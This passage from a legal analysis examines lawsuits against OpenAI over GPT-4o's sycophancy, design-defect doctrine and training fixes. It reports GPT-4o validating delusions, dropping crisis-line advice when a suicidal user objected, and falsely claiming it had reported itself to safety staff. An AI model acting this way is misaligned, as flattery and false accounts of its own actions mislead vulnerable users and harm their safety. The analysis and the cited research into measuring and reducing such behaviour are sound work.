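In Brooks's case, the alleged harm came almost entirely from ChatGPT agreeing with him. Unlike the Raines, Brooks also traces this agreement to training. He alleges that developers train language models to maximise human feedback, and cites the reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added in April 2025.

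Brooks also has figures from Steven Adler, an independent investigator who ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that label messages) on one of Brooks's long conversations with ChatGPT. Of more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged 83 per cent for excessive validation, 86 per cent for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for telling Brooks that he was special. Counting every message is much fairer than picking out the worst ones. But Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, and this one attracted attention because it went so badly. To prove that ChatGPT tends to behave this way, Brooks would need the same classifiers run on a large sample of other people's conversations, which OpenAI holds.

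Gemini's answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brooks was already looking for a second opinion when he asked Gemini, and that chat did not contain weeks of earlier discussion of the theory. A fair comparison would give both chatbots the same conversation history.

Brooks also cites ChatGPT's reply when he confronted it, that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight", as a sign that OpenAI was aware of what was happening to him. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot that agrees with everything would also agree with an accusation. In the same period, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had reported itself to OpenAI's safety staff. An email from OpenAI's support team is better evidence, because an employee wrote that Brooks's experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

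Brooks's lawyers made some mistakes that OpenAI could exploit. They attribute to OpenAI's "own research" the finding that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a quarrel. This would be valuable evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, but the finding appears to come from Cheng and colleagues. The lawyers also write that the defects cost Brooks "her job and apartment", and at one point call him "Allan Madden". Hannah Madden is another of their clients. Courts usually let plaintiffs correct such errors, but these suggest that the lawyers wrote the design count for a group of clients rather than around Brooks's delusion.

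A bigger problem for Brooks is that he may not be able to recover for his injury. He claims financial, reputational and emotional harm, and Ramakrishnan has pointed out that negligence law covers purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. Brooks has a much clearer case of sycophancy than the Raines, for whom it is a small part of the case, but their injury is one that every court recognises.

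### Carrier v. OpenAI

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal with borderline personality disorder, killed herself in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued in June 2026. Her *Complaint* has a separate heading for sycophancy, under which she alleges that GPT-4o offered Alice constant affirmation where a clinician would have challenged distorted beliefs and a friend might have disagreed.

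She also faults GPT-4o for dropping its suggestion that Alice call a crisis line. When Alice replied that such lines were useless and called the police on people, GPT-4o agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and told her it would not push the idea.

This resembles an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which assistants gave a correct answer, were asked "Are you sure?", and backed down. The chatbot gave good advice, then dropped it when the user objected, although it had learned nothing that made the advice wrong. Testers could measure how often a model does this, and jurors could judge it without deciding whether Alice was right about her girlfriend, whom GPT-4o allegedly called uncaring. OpenAI might answer that acknowledging a bad experience with crisis lines is a reasonable way to keep someone talking. It could add that GPT-4o gave Alice a crisis number at another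 point that week, which Carrier accepts.

Carrier also compares versions of the product. When Alice asked in March 2024 how to cope with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT's replies remained appropriate through 2024 and that later updates made them dangerous. The comparison is useful because the user is the same, but Alice's relationships and state of mind also changed in those months.

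Like Brooks, Carrier links the harm to the April 2025 update. Her example of the change is a reply from 21 April, three days before the general release began, so it supports her only if Alice was one of the trial users. OpenAI had withdrawn the update before Brooks's delusion began and before Alice's last conversations in June and July. OpenAI's frankest admissions therefore concern a version that was not in general use when any of these three people suffered the worst harm. Brooks and Carrier both allege that the withdrawal did not solve the problem. They may be right, but they will need measurements of the later versions to show it.

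The formal counts have changed much less than the story the complaints tell. Carrier's list of defects repeats the Raines' almost word for word and again leaves out sycophancy. She alleges that consumers do not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", a poor description of Alice's case. She does add that a new California statute stops OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaints probably share wording because Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, represents both Brooks and Carrier and helped write the Raines' original complaint.

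A more precise count would name a tendency, such as withdrawing safety advice when a suicidal user objects to it, and allege how often each version of GPT-4o did so. The plaintiffs probably cannot write that count until they see OpenAI's test results.

### The coordinated California cases

Seven plaintiffs, including Brooks, asked for one judge to handle their cases together with *Raine*. The court also received notice of four newer suits that it might add to the group, including one by First County Bank. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the bank, both clients of the law firm Edelson, opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the seven, so they had more to lose from a delay.

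Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), creating the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. He found the twelve cases complex and suitable for coordination but did not rule on their merits. He also paused them all, including any further challenge to the complaints, until the group had its own trial judge, so OpenAI could not use a demurrer to test the sycophancy theory in the meantime.

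*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, a May 2026 commentary in the National Law Review, said the court would still have to address the main legal issues, including whether ChatGPT is a product and whether a plaintiff can describe a feasible alternative design.

The seven plaintiffs told the Superior Court of California that their cases and *Raine* all involved "the same version of that product". That claim was a good argument for sharing witnesses and documents, but it is not quite accurate. According to Carrier, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in November 2024, in January 2025 and several times between April and July 2025. An update can change the model's weights and therefore its tendency to agree with users. If the judge holds a trial on whether GPT-4o had a common defect, the plaintiffs will have to establish which version each person used.

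### The Soelberg ruling

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. One of the twelve suits was brought against OpenAI in state court by First County Bank on behalf of the mother's estate. Emily Lyons, who administers the son's estate, sued in federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

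OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal court give way to a similar state case. The Daily Journal notes that courts do this only in "exceptional" circumstances. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

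Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on 13 April 2026 that Lyons's federal case could continue alongside the state case. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or whether it caused either death, so plaintiffs cannot cite the ruling as support for the theory that sycophancy is a defect.

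Judge Seeborg observed that GPT-4o might encourage delusions in a way that led to Adams's death but not to her son's suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other. If other judges take the same view, a plaintiff will need evidence about the particular kind of harm she suffered, not just a high general score for sycophancy. The ruling also means that a state jury and a federal jury could reach opposite conclusions about the same conversations.

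### The state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

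Consumer protection laws generally forbid deceptive and unfair business practices, whether a company sells goods or services. The states can therefore accept OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service and still win, and they need not prove a design defect or a safer alternative. They can instead use sycophancy as evidence of deception, if OpenAI promised a safe and reliable assistant while knowing that the model told people what they wanted to hear, or of manipulation, if OpenAI used flattery to keep people talking.

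The deception claim also has an advantage under the First Amendment, which does not protect misleading advertising. The states object to what OpenAI told its customers, not to what ChatGPT wrote. A claim that ChatGPT's replies manipulated people would let OpenAI raise the free speech defence again. The deception claim is harder to make for the period after April 2025, when OpenAI publicly admitted that GPT-4o had been sycophantic. The states would have to show that most users never heard of the admission, or that the company then falsely claimed to have fixed the problem.

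The Raines and Brooks make similar claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, but as private plaintiffs they use that law only to seek refunds of their subscription fees and court orders changing OpenAI's practices. Even a large victory for the states would not establish that a trained tendency can be a design defect.

### OpenAI's response

In court, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service and blames misuse and other causes for the injuries. Its public statements have been more conciliatory. On the day the Raines first sued, it acknowledged in a blog post that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" over a long conversation. It then introduced parental controls and an advisory council on well-being. The Raines object that the controls are optional and that OpenAI has not restored its old rule on refusals. When the eight states sued, the company pointed to its "industry-leading age-specific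 protections" and offered to work with them on industry-wide rules, Tech Policy Press reports.

In October 2025 OpenAI also published estimates of how many of its users are in crisis. According to Brooks's *Amended Complaint*, it found that about 0.07 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, and any group of 800 million will include many seriously ill people. But after publishing the figure, the company can hardly argue that such users are too rare to consider when it designs a model.

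In a post on X that October, which the Raines reproduce in their *First Amended Complaint*, Altman responded to the accusation that OpenAI built an agreeable chatbot to keep people hooked. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people with no such problems. He promised a version that could act like a friend for those who wanted one, "not because we are usage-maxxing". The Raines cite the post as proof that OpenAI still puts engagement before safety, though OpenAI could also use it to argue that warmth is a benefit its customers miss when it is gone.

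## Weighing the risks and benefits of an agreeable model

Even if a jury found that ChatGPT is a product and that its agreeableness hurt someone, it would still have to decide whether the agreeableness was a defect, because many well-designed products injure people. Courts use two main tests for design defects, and states disagree about which test applies and who has to prove what.

### Who has to prove what

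In 1970 Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a California building site when the load seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader needed outriggers (arms that brace it against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would trap an operator who had to get out quickly, and that the job required a crane.

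In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed a jury verdict for the manufacturer because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. The court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer.

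*Barker* also shifted the burden of proof in the risk-utility test. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because it has the technical knowledge. This would greatly help a chatbot plaintiff, who would still have to prove that the model's agreement contributed to his injury, but OpenAI would have to prove what users would lose with a less agreeable model. Jurors may also judge the design with hindsight, so careful testing is no defence.

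The Third Restatement leaves the burden of proof with the plaintiff. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Plaintiffs need not prove an alternative in a few situations. One is when a product is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no sensible person who knew the facts would use it, but ChatGPT clearly does not fit that description.

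Henderson and Twerski, the two law professors who drafted section 2(b), argue in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that most American courts already required an alternative design and that the consumer expectations test is unworkable on its own. Several state supreme courts have disputed their count. Clune (2024) found in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that sixteen jurisdictions, including Texas, Michigan and Massachusetts, use the risk-utility test and require an alternative. Only seven states still use the consumer expectations test in its original form. Most of the others combine the two tests.

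Many courts also use a list of seven factors that the law professor John Wade published in 1973. His list covers more than *Barker*'s, particularly on what users can do to avoid harm.

| Wade's factor | Applied to a sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the user and the public | High for the chatbot as a whole, disputed for its agreeableness |
| Likelihood and seriousness of injury | Serious but apparently rare, at a rate nobody has measured |
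| A safer substitute that meets the same need | Some rival models score much lower for sycophancy |
| The maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive | Probably good, though users may lose some warmth |
| The user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Poor for someone who believes what the chatbot tells him |
| The user's likely awareness of the danger | Growing among the public, but weakest in a user with a delusion |
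| The maker's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance | Good for subscribers, harder for people who use it free |

The third to sixth factors mostly favour a plaintiff who was ill or very young. The first two are much harder to assess, and a jury would have to weigh them against each other.

### What an ordinary user expects

In 1984 another car skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro. One of the Camaro's front wheels collapsed into the floor, and both her ankles broke. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that her jury should not have heard about consumer expectations, because people don't know from everyday experience how a car's frame should behave in a particular angled collision. The court upheld her $1.65 million award only because the mistake had probably made no difference to the verdict.

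The court kept the test for failures that anyone would recognise as unsafe, such as a car that explodes at a stoplight. In those cases the manufacturer cannot use experts to defend its trade-offs, and neither side can use them to tell jurors what consumers expect.

The help with suicide alleged in *Raine* is fairly close to the exploding car. Allan Brooks's case is harder. Most people would probably be surprised that ChatGPT could keep his mathematical delusion going for three weeks, but it is not obvious that they share a minimum standard for how firmly a chatbot should contradict someone.

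A surprising injury does not by itself prove a defect, as the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her new Tesla. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. She argued that no one expects a toddler to be able to drive a car. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled against her, because nearly every injury is unexpected and every product that hurt someone would otherwise fail the test. It also faulted her for not identifying a safety feature that ordinary consumers expect and her car lacked.

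A plaintiff who says that nobody expects a chatbot to validate a delusion is making much the same argument as Harcourt. He would do better to point to a particular safeguard that people rely on, if there is one. Harcourt also chose to rely only on consumer expectations, so when that argument failed she had no strict liability claim left. The Raines avoided this mistake by pleading both tests.

An older case is more favorable to plaintiffs. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), a woman had fallen seriously ill in 1980 with toxic shock syndrome, which her doctors traced to tampons. The danger was not yet widely known. A California appeals court allowed the consumer expectations test because she had every right to expect that a seemingly harmless product would not make her dangerously ill. Someone who started using ChatGPT for homework help could make the same argument.

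The argument in *West* weakens as the danger becomes better known, and OpenAI told the public about sycophancy in April 2025. Awkwardly, the consumer expectations test lets a company lower expectations by selling a flawed product for long enough. California limits this problem by treating consumer expectations as a minimum. The Supreme Court of California gave the example of a lawnmower with an unguarded hole, which could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole. In a state that uses only the consumer expectations test, a company might win by showing that everyone knows chatbots flatter people. Tobacco companies have sometimes asked for the test for a similar reason.

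Florida, which Rinkerman calls a "battleground" for chatbot liability, puts more weight on what the company led people to expect. William Aubin developed an incurable cancer after breathing asbestos dust on a construction site. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), the Supreme Court of Florida kept the consumer expectations test and refused to require proof of an alternative design, although either side may offer evidence of one. It reasoned that manufacturers should be responsible for the expectations they create through marketing.

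Under *Aubin*, a plaintiff could argue that people expected OpenAI's chatbot to be more honest than most because the company said it would be. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but few users have read it, so advertisements and statements inside the app would be better evidence of what people expected.

OpenAI might reply that a language model is too complicated for the consumer expectations test. According to Faegre Drinker's *Florida Appellate Court Authorizes the Use of the Risk-Utility Test* (2020), a Florida appeals court refused to apply that test to a complex device used in lung surgery. Clune takes this to mean that Florida now follows *Soule*. That reading seems too strong, because an intermediate court cannot overrule the state's supreme court. The court also stressed that patients encounter the device only through a doctor. People use chatbots directly, however, and form their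 own expectations of them.

### What agreeableness is worth

The risk-utility test is likely to matter more in most sycophancy cases. To apply it, a jury needs to know how users benefit from the agreeableness itself. ChatGPT's help with computer code doesn't count as such a benefit if a less agreeable version would write the same code.

The most obvious benefit of an agreeable model is warmth. People enjoy friendly conversation, and some who use chatbots have little of it elsewhere. A user may also be more willing to admit that he is suicidal if he doesn't expect a lecture, which gives the chatbot a chance to direct him to help. This second benefit could save lives, so a company would be right to present it to a jury.

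A chatbot can be warm without endorsing what the user believes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to someone who thinks passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is frightened and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. The company can still argue that warmth and agreement are hard to separate in training, as experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. A jury would then have to decide how much warmth a safer model would lose.

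Retention, meaning how many users come back, is a more doubtful benefit. Under a comment to section 2 of the Third Restatement, the effect of liability on corporate earnings is not a reason to call a design reasonable. Wade likewise considers a product's usefulness to the user and the public. *Barker* does count the "financial cost of an improved design", but this most naturally means the cost of building and running it. If lost sales counted too, a company could justify a dangerous feature by showing that it sold well.

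A company can argue that retention is indirect evidence of benefit to users, because people return to things they value. The Restatement's comment supports this to some extent, since it lists the range of choice available to consumers as a legitimate factor. But people also return to things they can't stop using, and return rates don't distinguish between the two. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that had left them less willing to repair a quarrel. Profit from engagement should therefore count only to the extent that other evidence shows users are better off.

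### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT provide the best real-world evidence that people value an agreeable model. The company withdrew it in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its "people-pleasing communication style".

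In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations at the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Customers rarely protest in the street over an old version of software, so OpenAI could reasonably tell a jury that these users had lost something they valued.

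It is less clear that users valued GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to PiunikaWeb, they had built creative projects and accessibility tools around the model, and some had formed emotional connections with it. OpenAI wrote that subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas off it. A novelist could miss the model's prose without wanting it to agree with her. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people enjoyed it less.

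The protesters were also a small and self-selected group. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since only subscribers could use it and they had to select it. But it does not support the idea that most users want an especially agreeable model.

Emotional attachment is harder to interpret, because it could show that GPT-4o was good for lonely people or that they had come to depend on it. OpenAI treats heightened attachment as a possible safety problem, and estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of it. A fairer test would randomly assign people to models that differed only in sycophancy, then compare their health, relationships and satisfaction after several months. Until someone runs that test, the protests are decent evidence that GPT-4o as a whole had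 benefits, but only weak evidence that those benefits came from its agreeableness.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT needs a model like GPT-4o, because it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But it kept selling developers access to the model, which suggests that it did not think GPT-4o was too dangerous to offer at all.

### A worked example

The risk-utility test is easiest to apply as a comparison between two versions of the same product. A design is defective if a safer version would prevent injuries that outweigh its added cost and anything users would lose. The test resembles Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent.

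In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Brooks's complaint wrongly includes suicidal users in the 0.07 per cent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The two groups most at risk therefore come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, or 1.76 million if no one belongs to both.

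Every other figure in this example is invented:

- Over a year, the model's agreeableness causes a severe injury to one in 10,000 of those 1.76 million people, or 176 people.
- A safer version would prevent half of these injuries.
- Each injury causes $2 million of harm.
- The safer version costs $20 million a year to develop, test and run.
- The average user would find the safer version slightly less pleasant, a loss worth 10 cents a year.

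The safer version would prevent 88 injuries, a benefit valued at $176 million. It would cost $20 million plus 10 cents for each of 800 million users, or $100 million in total. On these figures, the agreeable design is defective. The table shows what happens when the injury rate or the effect on ordinary users changes.

| Injuries caused by agreeableness | Effect on the average user | Harm prevented | Net cost of the safer version | Defective? |
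|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Loses 10 cents | $176 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | Loses 10 cents | $18 million | $100 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | Loses $1 | $176 million | $820 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gains 10 cents | $18 million | −$60 million | Yes |

Doubling the development cost would still leave the first design defective. The result would also hold if everyone in OpenAI's group with signs of psychosis also showed signs of suicidal planning, because 1.2 million people would still be at risk and the safer version would prevent $120 million of harm. False alarms could change the result. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If half of the 1.76 million were false alarms, the harm prevented would fall to $88 million and the first design would pass.

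The assumption that a safer version prevents half the injuries has some support. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations for OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and 52 per cent fewer in conversations about suicide. But a bad reply doesn't always lead to an injury, and many of the undesirable replies may have been bad for reasons other than sycophancy.

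The effect on ordinary users decides the result, because the calculation multiplies it by 800 million. With an injury rate of one in 10,000, the design stops being defective if the average user would lose more than about 20 cents a year without the flattery. Nobody knows whether the average user would lose more or less than that, or would lose anything at all. Sycophantic chatbots also give people worse advice and wrong facts, so a typical user might be better off without the flattery. In that case, as the last row shows, the design could be defective even if it almost never injured anyone severely.

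The injury rate is just as uncertain, but a plaintiff already has to address causation to win. The burden of proof could therefore decide many cases. In California, OpenAI would have to show that ordinary users would lose enough from a less agreeable model to justify the risk, while in Texas or Michigan the plaintiff would have to show the opposite.

Jurors are unlikely to do this calculation, and a company would be unwise to present it to them. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because Ford had weighed human lives against its profits when it decided not to fix a car's fuel system. The calculation is still useful for working out what evidence each side needs.

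### A design that nobody chose

OpenAI could argue that sycophancy is not a design, because no one decided that the model should flatter people. Ramakrishnan's view that a model's weights are discovered supports this argument, and so does the objection in the National Law Review that nobody can trace a reply to a particular piece of programming.

However, product liability has never required anyone to have chosen the dangerous property. In listing types of defect, the Supreme Court of California mentioned an earthmoving machine that was perfectly made but had no rear-view mirrors. The machine was just as dangerous whether its designers had decided against mirrors or never thought of them. A company that trains a model on thumbs-up ratings and doesn't test it for sycophancy has made much the same omission.

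The asbestos cases are an even closer comparison. Union Carbide did not give asbestos its power to cause cancer. In an earlier Florida case, the company argued that it sold a raw material, which couldn't have a defective design. The appeals court pointed to marketing in which the company claimed that a special process made its fibres go "twice as far" as other companies' asbestos. In *Aubin*, a lower court ruled for Union Carbide partly because Aubin had not shown that this process made the asbestos more likely to cause his cancer than it was in its natural state. The Supreme Court of Florida reversed that ruling.

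A language model is also made from material its developer didn't create, including a great deal of text in which people agree with each other. The developer processes this material into a product and advertises it. If Union Carbide could be liable for a natural property of its asbestos, OpenAI should arguably be liable for a tendency that its own training may have strengthened. The comparison is imperfect because scientists had linked asbestos to cancer years before Aubin breathed it, whereas a developer may not know what tendencies a new model has.

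Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at BakerHostetler, write in *USA Trends and Developments* that courts increasingly compare software features with things product liability already covers, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did with parental controls. This trend also weakens OpenAI's argument, since the comparison depends on what a feature does, whatever anyone intended. But their examples are mostly things that a company installs or leaves out, and a tendency spread across billions of weights isn't quite a feature in that sense.

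The argument that nobody chose the behaviour is stronger in states that follow section 2(b), which covers only foreseeable risks. A company might escape liability there for a strange tendency that no reasonable test would have found. The argument is unlikely to work for sycophancy, since researchers had described it by 2023 and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before the April 2025 update.

### Breaking the Model Spec

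A plaintiff could avoid the weighing of risks and benefits by claiming a manufacturing defect, which the Supreme Court of California described as a departure from "the manufacturer's intended result" or from other units of the same product. OpenAI stated in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, but GPT-4o was. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes an answer that goes against the company's safeguards as a "breakdown". If the Model Spec defines the intended result, GPT-4o departed from it, and the plaintiff wouldn't need to prove that a safer design existed.

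The usual objection to this argument, that every copy of GPT-4o had the same flaw, isn't decisive. If a factory used the wrong steel for an entire production run, every unit would depart from the plans and so have a manufacturing defect. Clune notes that manufacturing and design defects can merge when a whole product line has the same malfunction.

The Model Spec is hard to treat as a manufacturing plan because it sets a goal without specifying how to build a model that meets it. In *Soule*, an expert examined the bracket that held the Camaro's wheel and testified that poor welding had left it porous. An engineer can describe a sound weld and measure how far a particular one falls short. The Model Spec gives no acceptable rate of sycophancy and no set of weights that would achieve it. Any model will sometimes agree when it shouldn't, so if every departure from the Model Spec were a manufacturing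 defect, every model would be defective.

The theory would also cover most design claims. Every carmaker intends its cars to be safe, and if that intention counted as the plan, any unsafe car would depart from it. Courts created separate tests for designs because a product can match its specifications and still be dangerous. In practice, a company that was automatically liable whenever its model broke a published rule would publish vaguer rules or none.

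A manufacturing claim might work if something went wrong between training and release, for example if a company tested one version and accidentally deployed another. Otherwise, the Model Spec is more useful as evidence for a design claim. It can help show what OpenAI led people to expect, which matters in Florida. It can also help show that the company regarded sycophancy as a flaw, which makes it harder to present sycophancy as a benefit.

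### Harm to a few and benefit to many

The company's best argument on the merits is that a jury should consider all of ChatGPT's users. The jurors will have heard for weeks about one person who died, but nothing about the millions who had a pleasant conversation. General Motors made a similar complaint in *Soule*, arguing that the consumer expectations test encourages jurors to focus on one consumer and one accident. The Supreme Court of California responded by limiting the test and requiring jurors to weigh risks and benefits in complicated cases. It had earlier given the example of a carmaker that could move a fuel tank to prevent one type of explosion but cause more injuries in other, more common crashes.

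Companies can also cite cases about unusual reactions. The California Court of Appeal noted that courts had refused to apply the consumer expectations test to a rare side effect of a drug and to an allergic reaction. OpenAI might argue that a psychotic episode after months of chatting is a similarly unusual reaction. Even if a court agreed, the plaintiff could still use the risk-utility test.

The argument is right that a jury should count everyone's benefits, but the jury should also count everyone's injuries, including those of people who never sued. It also matters which benefits the jury counts. Clune reports that some courts have weighed a product's total benefits against its total risks, while others consider only the costs and benefits of the safety feature in dispute. Suppose ChatGPT is worth $50 a year to the average user, another invented figure. Its total benefit would be $40 billion,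 far more than the $352 million of harm from all 176 injuries in the example. If courts compared those totals, no popular product with rare injuries could be defective, however cheap it was to fix. Section 2(b) avoids this problem by comparing the product with an alternative, and most of *Barker*'s factors also support that comparison.

A chatbot company also has less need than most manufacturers to trade one group's safety against another's enjoyment. A drug company sells everyone the same pill and can't tell who will react badly. ChatGPT receives everything its users write, and OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. If OpenAI can detect signs of a delusion with reasonable accuracy, it can make the model firmer with those users and leave it friendly for everyone else. Ordinary users might then lose almost nothing, apart from those the system flags by mistake.

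If a firmer model would cost the public more than it saved, the agreeable design isn't defective and the people it injures get nothing under this theory. *Barker* did not make manufacturers insure everyone their products hurt, and to be compensated, a plaintiff has to show that the company should have built something else. That result may seem unfair, since in the example the 800 million users could cover the full $352 million for 44 cents each.

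## Safer designs a plaintiff could point to

In many states, a plaintiff who claims that an agreeable model is defective has to describe a less agreeable one that the company could have sold instead. Even in California, where the company has to justify its design, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible. Advising the defence side in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter predicts that the outcome of the chatbot cases will depend on evidence of a safer design.

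### What counts as proof

New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction, has jurors decide whether the plaintiff's proposed design was practical and technically feasible. They then compare its safety benefits with its costs and disadvantages, "including any diminished usefulness or diminished safety". The proposed design has to make the product safer overall, so one that would have saved this plaintiff but injured more people elsewhere doesn't count. A design that is only somewhat better isn't enough either, because several different designs can all be reasonably safe.

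A Texas statute also requires the safer design to have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the company's control, using "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge". A federal appeals court applied that statute in *Smith v. Louisville Ladder Co* and found only one Texas decision on the proof it requires. In that decision, *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), a driver had left the gear lever between reverse and park, and forces inside the transmission could push it towards reverse. An expert testified that a redesign would prevent this 99 per cent of the time. The Texas court held that a jury could accept the redesign as a safer design, so an alternative doesn't have to be perfect.

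The plaintiff need not build a prototype, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. But *Uncertainty Surrounding Design Defect* cites a case called *Lopez* for the rule that a promising idea engineers might perfect one day is not enough. Henley, in *DTCI*, a column by Indiana defence lawyers, notes that the subject is usually beyond lay jurors and calls for an expert. An opinion in a 2016 Connecticut case, published by Justia, notes that there are exceptions. Jurors could probably understand a missing age check without an expert.

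An expert can buy a car and take it apart, but retraining GPT-4o requires the weights and data, which OpenAI holds. Plaintiffs will therefore depend on discovery and on what OpenAI has published about its models. When Chicago firefighters sued the siren maker Federal Signal, an appeals court let their expert base an alternative design on the company's own data, according to the opinion published by Illinois Courts.

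A plaintiff who sues for negligence instead may still have to show an alternative design. *On Alternative Design Take Two* (2017), a post on the defence-side Drug and Device Law Blog, concludes that the overwhelming weight of precedent requires one in negligent design claims too.

### Changing what training rewards

For anyone hurt by the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, the simplest alternative design is the same update with the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings removed or given less weight. This change would have cost almost nothing to build, but it would have lost some information, since OpenAI says the signal is often useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This alternative would not help the case of someone who used a different version.

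A company can also penalise sycophancy directly during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

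These are the most useful figures a plaintiff has, because they come from the defendant and compare two models in the same product. They don't isolate the effect of the new reward signal, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. GPT-5 also had a 26 per cent lower share of factual claims containing an error, but it did worse than GPT-4o on some tests of hateful and sexual content.

A single penalty for agreement could teach a model to keep its answer even when it should change it. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to avoid this by splitting the reward into five parts. They had a model answer each question twice without pressure, once with each of two opposing sets of evidence. They then added a line such as "As an expert, I believe..." and rewarded the model for staying close to the unpressured answer for the same evidence. A model trained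 this way can still change its answer when the evidence changes, but it isn't rewarded for changing it just because someone claims to be an expert.

Sycophancy fell in all five models the researchers trained. It fell by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test where the question itself suggested a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from the training data. But when they trained without enough safeguards, the replies shrank to noncommittal answers of fewer than 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words. They fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on good answers and limiting how far it could move from them.

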